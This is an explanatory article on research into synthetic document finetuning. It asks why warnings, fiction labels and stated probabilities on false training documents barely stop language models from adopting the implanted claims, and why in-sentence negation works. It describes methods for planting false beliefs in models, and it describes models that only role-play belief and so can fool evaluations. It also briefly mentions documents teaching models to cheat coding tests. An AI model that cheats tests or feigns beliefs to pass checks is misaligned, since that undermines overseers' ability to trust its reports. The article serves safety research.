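# Whether training documents labelled as fiction or false still change what a language model believes

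## The question, and how a model's factual beliefs are changed and measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their factual knowledge from the text they train on. Much of that text is not meant to be taken as fact, such as novels, satire, thought experiments, and hoaxes quoted in order to debunk them. Human readers can usually tell because the text has a frame, which is a marker of its status such as "a novel" on the cover or a note that the story is fabricated. Researchers have a fairly simple way to test whether a frame in the training text affects what the model later states as fact.

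In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) invented the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, a race Noah Lyles won. They generated a varied set of documents that treat Sheeran's win as real, and wrapped each one in several sentences stating that the content is false and that nobody should believe it. Then they trained a model on the wrapped documents and asked it about the race.

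A person who had read the same documents would name Lyles, and might add that a made-up story about Sheeran is going round. A model that had learned both the story and the label marking it as fiction or false would answer likewise. But a model could also learn the story without the label, in which case it would name Sheeran. The trained model mostly named Sheeran, even though it had mostly rejected the story when the documents were only in its prompt.

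### Training on a text and reading it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training takes an existing text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next, and after each batch of text an optimiser shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. The formula has no term for truth. In a document headed "this story is fabricated", the tokens of the warning and the tokens of the story enter the sum on the same footing, and the weights move to make both more likely. The objective leaves open whether the story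 stays tied to its warning or spills over into answers about the real Olympics.

Pretraining applies this loss to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, starting from random weights. Developers then train the resulting model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, on far less data. Most experiments on framed falsehoods fine-tune a finished chat model, since pretraining a large model from scratch for every false claim would cost too much.

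Fine-tuning can change every weight, but most experimenters use low-rank adapters (LoRA). The method freezes each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows, $B$ has only $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ alone. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns and a rank $r$ of 64, that means about 1 million trainable numbers in place of 67 million.

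Putting a text in a model's prompt differs from training the model on it. The prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect ends with the conversation. While the model writes its answer, it can still use any label that marks the text as fiction or false. After training, the documents are gone and only the changed weights remain. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a short research note, tested both methods by telling Qwen3-32B that "Qwen3" believes some claim even though the claim is false. With that statement in the prompt, the model never adopted the claim. Training on documents to the same effect led it to adopt harmless claims to a moderate degree, and claims that would hurt the user to a much smaller degree.

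### Synthetic document finetuning

The standard way to give a model a false belief on purpose is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model further on many machine-written documents that all treat one chosen claim as true. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, building on earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. The method was intended for safety research, for instance to replace a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry with plausible falsehoods, or to plant a belief that would lead a misaligned model to reveal itself. Anthropic also uses SDF to align its Claude models, with documents that fit the company's written constitution for Claude. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) refined the method and tested it more thoroughly than any earlier work.

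1. The researchers start from a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, the context supplies an invented discoverer, brain scans, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that profited. Some of this detail closes gaps. If gravity fell off with the cube of distance, a reader would want to know what happened to the length of the year.
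2. From the context come a few key facts, and for each of them a language model lists the types of document in which the fact might turn up, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
3. The model expands each type into specific document ideas.
4. It writes several full documents for each idea, with the universe context in its prompt.
5. It criticises and rewrites each document. Wang and colleagues at first credited this step with a large gain in belief. In June 2025 they corrected themselves: a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, and once they fixed it, revision brought only a modest benefit.
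6. The researchers put the same short tag at the head of every document, leave the tag out of the loss, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages from a public collection called C4.
7. They train a chat model on the mixture with the pretraining loss.

The sixth step is there because a model trained only on documents about one claim starts to bring up the claim where it isn't relevant. After training on a false account of the drug Relyvrio, for example, it may mention the drug to someone who asked about careers in health policy. The tag and the web text make such mentions less common but leave the belief largely intact.

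Slocum and colleagues' standard run trains Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each (20 million tokens in total) and 40,000 web documents. Each run normally implants a single claim. Having Claude 3.5 Haiku write the synthetic documents costs around $80 per claim. The model usually begins to believe the claim with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more implausible claims require more.

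Two findings about what makes the documents effective are relevant to frames. First, realism matters little. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context or having them state the claim directly raised belief considerably, while making them look authentic raised it much less. Llama itself rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, yet still learned from them. Second, using a wider range of document prompts, with the total held at 40,000 documents, hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly increased its use of the claim in indirectly related reasoning.

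Two checks suggest that the results are not artefacts of the artificial training method, at least for documents without frames. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models new information about as well as the same number of tokens of real news about events that postdated the models' knowledge. They also found that full fine-tuning implanted obviously false claims more strongly than LoRA did, so the effect does not depend on using an adapter. Slocum and colleagues found that even a rank-1 adapter produced strong belief after ten passes through the data, although it did much worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass.

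### Four classes of claim

A false claim is easier to implant when the model has little reason to doubt it, so Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 test claims by prior plausibility. One criterion is the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its pretraining text ends.

| Class | Example | What the model has against it |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in its training data |
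| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the actual event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

These classes are rules of thumb, but they track a quantity that Slocum and colleagues measured before training, the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted belief after training well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. The model's own ratings of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted it much less well. Mayne and colleagues place the Sheeran claim at the egregious end, and all the models they tested rejected it before training.

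Scores for claims about events after the cutoff need careful interpretation. The researchers picked newsworthy true events, which tend to be surprising, so an untrained model often rates the false version as more likely. The published rates also exclude refusals, and the untrained model refused about half of the open questions about these events, while the trained model refused about a fifth.

### Scoring belief

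The belief rate is the share of test answers that treat the implanted claim as true. Researchers collect those answers in several ways.

The simplest test is an open question on the topic. For example, a model trained on the claim that professionals bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) might be asked how hot an oven should be for a cake. In a multiple-choice test, one option fits the claim and another fits the truth. In a harder test, the model reads two full accounts, the false universe context and a true counterpart, and has to reason about which is more likely to be correct. Wang and colleagues regard this comparison as their most stringent measure, and it showed belief falling steadily as the claims grew less plausible.

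Other tests never mention the claim. The model may be asked to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety rules in a commercial kitchen, or make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few assumptions) of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. That estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run, so little in the task would prompt a model that had only memorised a sentence about 450°F to use it.

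For free-form answers, a second language model acts as judge. In the work of Slocum and colleagues this was Claude 4 Sonnet. The judge receives both accounts, the question and the answer, and decides whether the answer fits the false account, fits the true one, or is ambiguous. Ambiguous answers drop out, so with $F$ answers on the false side and $T$ on the true side,

$$\text{belief rate} = \frac{F}{F + T}.$$

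The belief rate excludes ambiguous answers, so a model that gave 20 false answers, 5 true ones and 25 ambiguous ones would have a belief rate of 80%. The rate therefore depends heavily on how the judge is told to classify answers that mention nothing specific to the false account, and those instructions differ between tests. Such an answer normally counts as true on questions about the claim's consequences, but it counts as ambiguous on Fermi estimates. This makes it safer to compare rates within a test than between the two.

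Other groups score belief differently. Mayne and colleagues ask 50 questions of four types about each claim, including some meant to catch a model that only repeats the claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use a stricter test. They trained a single model to accept whatever fact is placed in a special slot of its prompt, and they count an answer as belief only if the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. The original model, before this training, almost never passed, because when it went along with a fact, it nearly always mentioned where the fact had come from.

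### What "belief" means here

All of these scores measure behavior. Wang and colleagues define belief loosely as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts" and leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Sutradhar and Roger likewise mean only that the model behaves as if it believed the claim. By this definition, belief comes in degrees, and a model can show it in one setting and not in another. For example, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the inverse square law as correct when shown both.

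A model that is only pretending to believe a claim can score as well as one that believes it. In the blog post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a researcher repeated part of the study by Wang and colleagues and added a control, an ordinary Llama model instructed to pretend that the false claim was true. It scored 100% on all four of the original measures, and close to that even under prompts designed to shake the belief. Slocum and colleagues also tried an instruction to pretend. Their model did well on open questions and multiple choice, but its score dropped when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, while models that had been through SDF kept affirming the claim. The two experiments used different prompts and claims, which may explain the conflicting results. A high score on the simple measures cannot rule out role-play, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a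 Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the same point about SDF in general. Tests of a model's internal activations are another way to address the problem.

For the question about frames, though, the behavioural sense of belief is a reasonable place to start. If someone asks a chatbot who won the 100 metres, without asking it to pretend, and it names Sheeran, the frame in the training documents has not prevented a false answer, whatever is going on inside the model.

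A frame can fail because the model does not recognise that a document is marked as false, or because it recognises this but still learns the content as fact. One can test recognition by putting a framed document in the prompt and asking the model whether it is trustworthy. When Slocum and colleagues did this with documents that opened with a disclaimer, the models easily found the disclaimer and classed the documents as false, yet training on those documents still implanted the more plausible claims. This suggests that the models recognised the frame but did not apply it. However, the test only shows what a model can do when asked, and nobody asks during training. Slocum and colleagues accept that the models may not use this ability during training, or may use it and absorb the content anyway. The distinction between the two failures matters in practice because a longer or more conspicuous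 warning could help if the model misses the frame, but would do little if the model recognises the frame and does not apply it.

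## Experiments that put a warning at the top of false documents

The first experiments with warnings on false training documents tested whether synthetic document finetuning (SDF) would still work on more capable models. Such a model might recognize that a document is machine-written and that its main claim is false. It might also know about SDF from published research and guess what its developers are doing. To test this without waiting for such a model, Slocum and colleagues put a plain statement of falsity at the top of each document. If the warnings failed, that would mean SDF could survive this kind of detection, but it would also undermine the hope that a label will keep invented content out of a model's beliefs. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, credits them with first observing that such disclaimers do little.

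### The wording of the warnings

Slocum and colleagues tried three warnings. In each run they put one of them on every synthetic document.

- The generic prefix was a single sentence. It identified the text as a synthetic document that someone had inserted into training data to make language models "believe something false".
- The Makebelievistan prefix was meant to be harder to overlook, and called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".
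- The fact-specific preamble began with the generic sentence, then summarised the false universe context and pointed out which parts of it were false.

The generic warning doesn't identify which claim is false. A document about Roman concrete may contain many true statements about volcanic ash and harbour walls, so a reader who knows only that something in it is wrong can't be sure that the methane is the problem. A model could therefore treat the document as containing an error and still learn the implanted claim. The fact-specific preamble identifies the false claim, but it has to repeat the false account to deny it, so the model sees the account twice in every document.

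None of the three prefixes quite labels the text as fiction. The Makebelievistan prefix comes closest, because the country is obviously made up, but it presents the text as a fake rather than a story. The other two describe an attempt to deceive.

After training the model, the researchers asked it questions with no warning attached. Some questions were open-ended, some were multiple choice, and some asked the model to compare a false account with a true one. They tested egregious claims, subtle claims and claims about events before the model's knowledge cutoff, but no claims about events after it.

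### Belief fell only for egregious claims

Slocum and colleagues published the results as bar charts without a table of values, so only the direction of each change is clear. The two chat rows come from a variant in which they trained on conversations instead of documents.

| Warning | Egregious claims | Subtle and before-cutoff claims |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prefix on documents | Lower belief | Little or no change |
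| Makebelievistan prefix on documents | Lower belief | Little or no change |
| Fact-specific preamble on documents | Lower belief | Little or no change |
| Notice of falsehood in the user's turn of a chat | Lower belief | No change |
| Notice of falsehood in the assistant's turn of a chat | Lower belief, by slightly less | No change |

The researchers were surprised that the warnings did so little to stop the models from believing the more plausible claims, since the models could recognise the warnings when asked. They leave open whether the models failed to use that ability during training, or used it and absorbed the claims anyway.

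The results with more conspicuous warnings make it less likely that the model simply overlooked a short sentence. If it had, the Makebelievistan prefix or a whole paragraph of corrections should have helped with the plausible claims, and neither did. But a model that never assesses documents during training would ignore any warning, however conspicuous, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

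Models can also fail to act on a correct judgement about documents they are given in the prompt rather than in training. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, gives models documents from better and worse sources in the prompt. All the models tested could identify the better sources but did not consistently act on that judgement. The gap was considerably smaller, and sometimes absent, in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A model has no comparable chance to reason about a document while it is being trained on it.

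### Why egregious claims might be different

One natural interpretation is that the model combines the warning with its prior knowledge. It has strong grounds to reject an inverse cube law of gravity, which the warning reinforces, but much weaker grounds to reject a claim about what Roman concrete absorbs. If so, the warning does affect the model during training, but is enough to prevent a false belief only when prior knowledge also counts against the claim.

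A more mundane interpretation is that belief in egregious claims is fragile, so anything that makes training slightly less effective may weaken that belief first. Slocum and colleagues saw this in an experiment without warnings. They cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Belief in the more plausible claims held up. But on open questions about one egregious claim, that programmers routinely use an "ignore below" comment to make code reviewers skip a section, belief fell from 80% to 50%.

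A header can also weaken belief even if it has no meaning. When the researchers included the standard recipe's document tag in the loss, belief fell, most on the comparison of two accounts and on questions about the claim's consequences. They do not state whether the loss covered the warnings. They also report no control run with a neutral header of the same length, such as a copyright notice, which would be needed to isolate the effect of a warning's meaning.

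The tag itself is unlikely to explain why the warnings failed. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a set of notes from the AI safety group Apollo Research, reports that the group's models learned the implanted information but did not bring it up on tasks where it was relevant. The group dropped the tag, and in some experiments the ordinary web text too, to make the models more likely to use the information. So the standard recipe, which includes both, if anything makes models less likely to use an implanted claim, yet models trained with it still came to believe the plausible claims.

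The size of the training set also matters for the plausible claims. If a warning made each document only a quarter as effective, the full set of 40,000 would still have the effect of 10,000 unmarked documents, which is usually enough to produce belief, and a test of direct questions might show almost no change. The results therefore show that a warning does not block belief when there are this many documents, which is weaker than showing that documents with a warning are as effective as those without. The comparison of two accounts is a more informative test, because belief on it keeps rising as the number of documents grows and so had more room to fall. Belief in the plausible claims did not fall on that test either.

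### Warnings inside chats

Chat models learn much of their behavior from conversations, so they might learn a false claim less readily from a conversation than from a web page. To test this, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write synthetic chats in place of documents. The model listed categories of conversation in which the implanted claim could come up, proposed specific conversations, and wrote both sides. In one chat, a user designing a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on oven temperatures, and the assistant recommends 450°F for cakes as an established professional standard.

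Developers normally compute the loss only on the assistant's words, but doing so here weakened the model's belief. When the loss also included the user's words, chats instilled belief as well as documents did, so the researchers used that version to test the warnings. They put a notice that the information was false at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. In both positions, the notice affected belief only in egregious claims, and its effect was slightly larger in the user's message.

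The failure is more striking when the assistant gives the warning. In that case, the training text has the assistant say that the information is false and then give it as advice. A model that had learned the warning and the advice together would have reason to distrust the advice, yet belief in the plausible claims was no lower. The chat format did make a difference in another experiment, where a system prompt telling the model to pretend that the false account was true kept it from believing the claims in all the classes tested.

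### Models that know about the method

A warning that refers to documents "inserted into LLM training data" may mean little to a model whose training data didn't cover the practice. Llama 3.3 70B predates most of the published work on synthetic document finetuning (SDF), so Slocum and colleagues taught it about the method using Anthropic's earlier blog post on SDF, after removing references to the claims they were testing.

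In one version, they trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the post and then on the false documents, to imitate a future model whose pretraining data included information about SDF. In another, they took models that already held the false beliefs and put the post in the system prompt. This is less realistic, but it ensures the information is in the model's context when it answers. Neither version lowered belief, even for egregious claims. These tests also included events after the cutoff.

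The blog post describes how researchers implant beliefs in general, and a model could absorb all of it without connecting it to the false documents about ovens or gravity. Those documents also had no warning. The researchers did not test knowledge of SDF together with a notice on each document that it was an instance of SDF, which would have given the model the best chance.

### Documents that look fake, and sources that look reliable

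Models can also recognise a synthetic document without a label. Slocum and colleagues asked models to rate 40 training documents on each of six claims, from 1 (human-written) to 10 (synthetic). The original Llama model often rated documents without the explicit warning nearly as high as documents with it. The warning's statement that a document was synthetic therefore added little information for Llama, and only the statement that it was false was new.

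Models trained with SDF rated the synthetic documents about the topic they were trained on as more realistic than the original model did. For some of the more plausible claims, such as the false report that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, they rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than actual web pages. A model that has already learned from a set of fake documents is therefore worse at judging them, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to vet its own training data.

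Revising the documents had mixed effects on how realistic they looked. The revision step was partly meant to remove signs that they were synthetic, but Claude 4 Sonnet rated revised documents as more synthetic than unrevised ones. The original Llama's ratings barely changed, and the SDF models rated the revised documents as slightly more realistic.

Making documents realistic also strengthens belief much less than making them consistent and stating the claim directly, so it is less surprising that the warnings fail. A warning at the top doesn't change the body of the document, which still states the claim as clearly and as often. Contradictions inside the body do weaken belief, perhaps because they give the model different content to learn.

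The apparent credibility of the source mattered little too. The researchers had reason to expect otherwise, since earlier work suggested that models learn to give more weight to reliable-looking sources. They took their finished documents and had Claude make minimal changes to produce four alternative sets:

- one that attributed everything to well-known, credible people and institutions;
- one that used invented but believable names;
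- one that removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility;
- one that replaced technical language with everyday language.

The sets with real names, invented names and no names produced the same level of belief. Rewriting the documents in everyday language lowered belief on some tests, mostly on the comparison of two accounts. Those accounts are full of technical language, so the model may have been less prepared for them. The rewriting was also less precise than changing names and often made the documents more generic. Slocum and colleagues say it is difficult to tell which change lowered belief.

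All four sets present the claim in earnest. None attributes it to a source that readers have reason to distrust, such as a satirical newspaper or a known hoaxer. The experiment shows that citing sources with good credentials does little to strengthen a model's belief in a claim that 40,000 documents already repeat, but it does not test whether citing untrustworthy sources would weaken that belief.

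### One model, and the most receptive one

The warning experiments on documents mainly used Llama 3.3 70B. That choice could affect the results, because Slocum and colleagues developed their pipeline on Llama 3 70B, which showed the strongest implanted beliefs of the open models they compared. They can't tell whether Llama is unusually receptive or they had tuned the method to it. Some Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models scored about 20% lower on multiple choice and on the comparison of accounts. If training implants plausible beliefs less firmly in those models, a warning might do more to prevent those beliefs.

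Size alone does not seem to stop a model from believing false claims it is trained on. The researchers implanted six claims in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models believed the claims as much as the smaller ones on open questions, and more on the other two tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which they trained on synthetic chats, showed the same pattern, and the largest model believed the claims most strongly. This may be because larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data. But none of these training sets had warnings, so the researchers measured only how well the models learned the claims. Larger models may also be better at understanding a warning.

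*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an essay about training models on made-up examples of good AI behaviour, predicts that capable models will recognise such texts as fabricated, partly because nothing else in the training data refers to them, and that this recognition will outweigh the texts' influence. It also speculates that the models could come to mistrust their developers. Slocum and colleagues accept that greater awareness could in principle weaken SDF, but they found no sign of this in the models they tested, apart from the drop on egregious claims.

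Later experiments filled some of the gaps by using more extensive labels and other models. Mayne and colleagues based the first experiment in *Negation Neglect* directly on the disclaimer result. Penman trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on documents with notices before and after the text. It identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

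## Experiments with negations, fiction labels and stated probabilities

Slocum and colleagues tried short warnings, which lowered belief only in egregious claims. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues tested much longer and more insistent warnings, mainly on a larger model. Belief in the false claims still rose almost as much as it did with no warning. It also rose when the researchers labelled the content as fiction or gave it a 3% chance of being true. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim worked best, but this is rarely practical in fiction.

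### The claims and the documents

The researchers made up six claims. Some are absurd, such as that Sheeran won Olympic gold or that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. Another is that Brennan Holloway works as a dentist. Holloway is an invented person, so a model has no prior knowledge that contradicts the claim.

For each claim, the researchers generated about 10,000 varied documents that treat it as true. The Sheeran set includes Reddit threads in which people argue over whether the singer should have spent £4 million on a training facility. The main experiment compares three versions of these documents:

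- Positive documents present the claim as fact, with no annotation.
- Negated documents have a denial several sentences long before the text and another after it.
- Documents with repeated negations also have a reminder directly before and directly after every sentence that refers to the claim. They average 1,684 tokens.

The annotations are clear. One that Penman quotes describes the scenario as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end" and the achievement, the preparation for it and the surrounding details as untrue.

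The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each false claim. The 50 test questions about each claim included open-ended and fill-in-the-blank questions.

### Belief rates with and without negations

Before training, the belief rate averaged 2.5% across the six claims. Training on the positive documents raised it to 92.4%, and training on the negated documents raised it to 88.6%. The annotations therefore reduced the increase by about 4%, from 89.9 percentage points to 86.1. Repeated negations led to similar belief, even though a denial came before and after every sentence about the claim.

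When the researchers put the negated documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the belief rate was 15.3%. That is higher than the 2.5% without any documents, so the story had some effect despite the warnings, but far below the rate after training on the same texts.

The average of 88.6% over six claims leaves little room for claims that the model went on rejecting. No claim can score above 100%, so even the lowest-scoring one must have ended above 31%. The effect was strongest for the more plausible claims, as one would expect from the earlier work.

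Still, Slocum and colleagues saw a clear drop in belief in egregious claims with much weaker warnings, while Mayne and colleagues saw little drop on average with much stronger ones. One likely reason is that Mayne and colleagues implanted the claims more firmly. They changed the document pipeline in several ways that they informally report improve implantation. If belief in egregious claims falls easily only when training has barely established it, warnings would have less effect after a stronger pipeline. This explanation is a guess, because the two groups also used different models and claims.

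Penman wonders whether the model neglects the frame because the frame takes up so few tokens compared with the rest of the document. This can't be the main cause, because belief was about as high with repeated negations, where denials surround every relevant sentence and make up a good part of the text.

Mayne and colleagues found the same effect in all three other models they tested: Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. *Research note on negated reward hacking*, an informal outside check on a different model, found that documents about ways to cheat on coding tests taught the model to mention those cheats whether or not the documents had warnings. This check measured knowledge rather than belief.

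### The same documents on a much smaller model

Penman provides the most useful independent check. He mixed the Sheeran and dentist documents from Mayne and colleagues one to one with ordinary web text and chat data, and trained Qwen3-8B on the mixture for 656 steps. He also made up 74 subjects, 24 of them novelists and the other 50 each from a different field, and trained on each one in a separate 20-step run.

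Penman's scoring is stricter than checking only for the claim itself. An answer that builds on the story, for example by inventing opening hours for Holloway's practice, counts as absorbing it. An answer counts as resisting only if it is coherent and treats the content as false. The table shows the share of answers that resisted.

| Subject | Plain documents | Documents with negations |
|---|---|---|
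| Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% |
| Holloway the dentist | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented entities | 7% | 12% |

The negations helped a little with the 50 entities and not at all elsewhere. Averaged over the four rows, resistance was 15% without negations and 9% with them, but the plain dentist runs varied too much (the margin of error is 20 points either way) to conclude that negations make matters worse. Penman also questioned the model every five steps during the long runs. In both conditions, its answers started close to the original ones and moved towards belief as it trained on more documents, and the negations did little to slow this.

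Penman's main experiment shows that Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is large enough to store a claim together with the fact that it is fictional. He built a module called Goggles that alters the weight updates during training but leaves the text unchanged. Models trained through it on documents with no annotation identified the content as fictional about 91% of the time. Ordinary training on labelled documents does not achieve this.

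### Fiction labels and a stated 3%

Besides denials, Mayne and colleagues tested four other epistemic qualifiers, or statements about how much a reader should believe the content. One labelled the claim as fictional, and another gave it a 3% probability of being true. They placed each qualifier in two ways, first as a passage before and after the document, and then around every sentence that refers to the claim.

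These runs used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose average belief rate was 12.0% before training. After training, the rate was above 97% for every qualifier in both placements.

This is the most direct test of the fiction question so far. The fiction label lowered the rate of belief by less than three percentage points, since the rate without labels can't have been over 100%. With scores this close to 100%, the experiment can't show whether a fiction label works slightly better than a stated probability, or whether repeating the label at every sentence helps. It also can't show that fiction labels are weaker than flat denials, because the 88.6% for denials came from a different and much larger model.

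A reader who accepted the 3% label would consider Sheeran's victory very unlikely but possible, and a model with that view should have a belief rate near zero. The trained model's belief rate was 97%, and it answered as though the label had been absent. If it had taken in the number even roughly, it might have been only somewhat too confident.

An important limit of the fiction result is that the labels were added to documents written as if the claim were true, such as news reports about Sheeran. A real story usually has other signs that it is fiction, such as invented dialogue, a narrator who knows what people are thinking, or characters who appear nowhere else. The experiment therefore tests the label alone, on documents whose genre suggests they are factual. A model might well treat a false claim differently if the claim appeared in an actual story, and some readers of the paper suggested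 testing this.

### Corrections, and denials inside the sentence

Mayne and colleagues then looked for a way to stop the model from believing the claim. They first added explicit corrections to the annotations, so that the Sheeran documents also said that Noah Lyles won the race. The average belief rate fell from 88.6% to 39.9%, which means the model still gave the false version in about two answers out of five. Corrections worked worst for the more plausible claims.

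A correction, unlike a denial, gives another answer. In documents that only deny Sheeran's victory, his is still the only name connected with the gold medal. When the documents also name Lyles, the model learns two competing answers, and for the absurd claims its earlier training supports the correction. This would explain why corrections help most with claims that contradict what the model had already learned, though Mayne and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

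Local negation was far better at preventing belief. The researchers generated new documents that treat the claim as a myth in the text itself, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". They tested this on two of the claims, and the belief rates were 0% and 7%.

The 7% was for the claim that Holloway is a dentist, and most of it seems to reflect word association rather than belief. The model denied the claim in open-ended answers and tended to write "dentist" only when it had to fill a gap in a sentence. Thousands of documents about how Holloway is not a dentist had linked his name to the profession, and the model had learned nothing else about him. Mayne and colleagues checked this by leaving every word related to dentistry out of the loss, so that the model still read those words but did not learn to produce them. This lowered the measured belief rate from 7% to 1.6%.

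"The following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" mean the same thing to a human reader, but models learn very different things from them. This difference rules out several plausible explanations.

The simplest explanation, that language models are bad at negation, doesn't fit because local negation worked. Another is that the model has become reasonably suspicious. Someone who read 10,000 documents insisting that Sheeran did not win an Olympic medal might wonder why they were written, and might even think it more likely that he had won one. But that suspicion would be just as reasonable however the denials were phrased, so it can't explain why the phrasings had different effects.

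The remaining difference is where the denial appears. In a negated document, any sentence about the race, read alone, asserts that Sheeran won. The denial is in a neighbouring sentence, and a model can learn to predict both without combining them. In a document with local negation, no sentence asserts the victory, so the model has no such claim to learn separately from its denial. Mayne and colleagues attribute the failure to an inductive bias in training towards representing the claims as true.

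The experiment shows that a model can be trained on thousands of documents about a false claim without coming to believe it, but it doesn't isolate which feature of those documents is responsible. The locally negated documents were new texts, written throughout from the point of view that the claim is a myth, so they differ from the annotated ones in much more than the position of the word "not". An article that debunks a rumour has a different structure from one that reports a victory, and it probably contains less colourful detail about training facilities.

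*We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, an essay on prompts meant to contain bad behaviour during training, draws on the same contrast to suggest that such prompts might work better if the model acknowledged the unwanted behaviour at the point where it occurs. Mayne and colleagues also tested behaviour, using chat transcripts flagged as misconduct, and got less uniform results. One of the researchers recalls that belief in the more egregious claims was near zero when half of the documents asserted the claim and half denied it locally, so local negation may even prevail over competing assertions.

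Fiction can't use this remedy because its sentences assert events outright. A novel states that the detective entered the house, and the information that this never happened is on the cover, in the library catalogue or in the reader's head. Novels therefore have the same structure that failed in the annotated documents. Writing about fiction comes closest to local negation. A reviewer may write "in the film, Sheeran wins the race", which marks the claim's status within the sentence.

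### A famous novelist's name

One independent researcher followed up the paper with a few fine-tuning runs and at first seemed to have found a label that works. Simply stating that the document was false had almost no effect, but belief fell considerably when a notice of about the same length attributed the text to a known fiction author or said that a credible expert had called the content false. The researcher reasoned that models have learned how to treat texts credited to novelists because they were trained on many of them, whereas a bare logical denial at the top of an article is unnatural.

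Because the runs used a single claim, if a notice lowers belief in Sheeran's medal, they can't show why. The model may have learned to treat work by this author as fiction, or it may have learned from the notice's particular wording that Sheeran won no medal. The first explanation, if it held up, would be good news for pretraining data, where novels usually come with an author's name.

Another reader raised this objection, and the researcher checked and agreed that the result was largely due to differences in phrasing. Any mention of athletics or medals in a notice seemed to make a considerable difference, possibly because it directed the model's attention to the subject. The researcher found it hard to reproduce the effect with general notices that did not mention the subject.

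The test therefore gives little support to the idea that a novelist's name marks a text as fiction during training. It weakly suggests that a notice has more effect when it refers to the specific claim, which would fit with the partial success of corrections. Even this is uncertain, because the fact-specific preamble in the earlier experiments also identified the false claim and did not lower belief when that claim was plausible. A better version of the novelist test would use many claims, attach each author's name to some of them at random, and keep the rest of the wording the same.

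### An earthquake mistaken for a film

One of the researchers behind *Negation Neglect* also described a case in which a model treated unlabelled false content as fiction. Kimi K2.5 was trained on documents describing a magnitude 9 earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked what major events had happened in San Francisco that year, the model often brought up the earthquake in its chain of thought, then dismissed it as fictional, for instance as something from the 2015 disaster film *San Andreas*. The researcher searched the documents for mentions of fiction that could have suggested this and found nothing obvious.

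The same thing happened occasionally with other claims. Adding negations to the documents never seemed to make it much more common.

The researcher suggests, with low confidence, that a model treats a claim as fiction only if the claim fits a fictional world the model has already learned about. Claims about wizards and Hogwarts fit Harry Potter, and a ruined San Francisco fits disaster films. A report that Sheeran won a sprint doesn't fit any story the model has learned, and labelling the report as fiction doesn't supply one. If that is right, the models can mark content as fiction, but they do so because of the content itself and mostly not because of a label.

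This is an anecdote about one model and mainly one claim. The researcher later thought that the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the weights, had probably been too low in these runs. The earthquake claim may therefore have been only weakly implanted, making it easier for the model to reject through reasoning. A further test could train the model on the same documents at a higher learning rate and check whether the film still comes up in its reasoning.

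The case also shows that the belief rate can't distinguish a model that recalls the earthquake story and rejects it from one that was never trained on it, since both give a correct final answer. Only the chain of thought shows that the first model learned the story.

### Objections about the training method

Several readers of the paper suspected that the effect comes from the way the models were fine-tuned and would vanish under more natural training.

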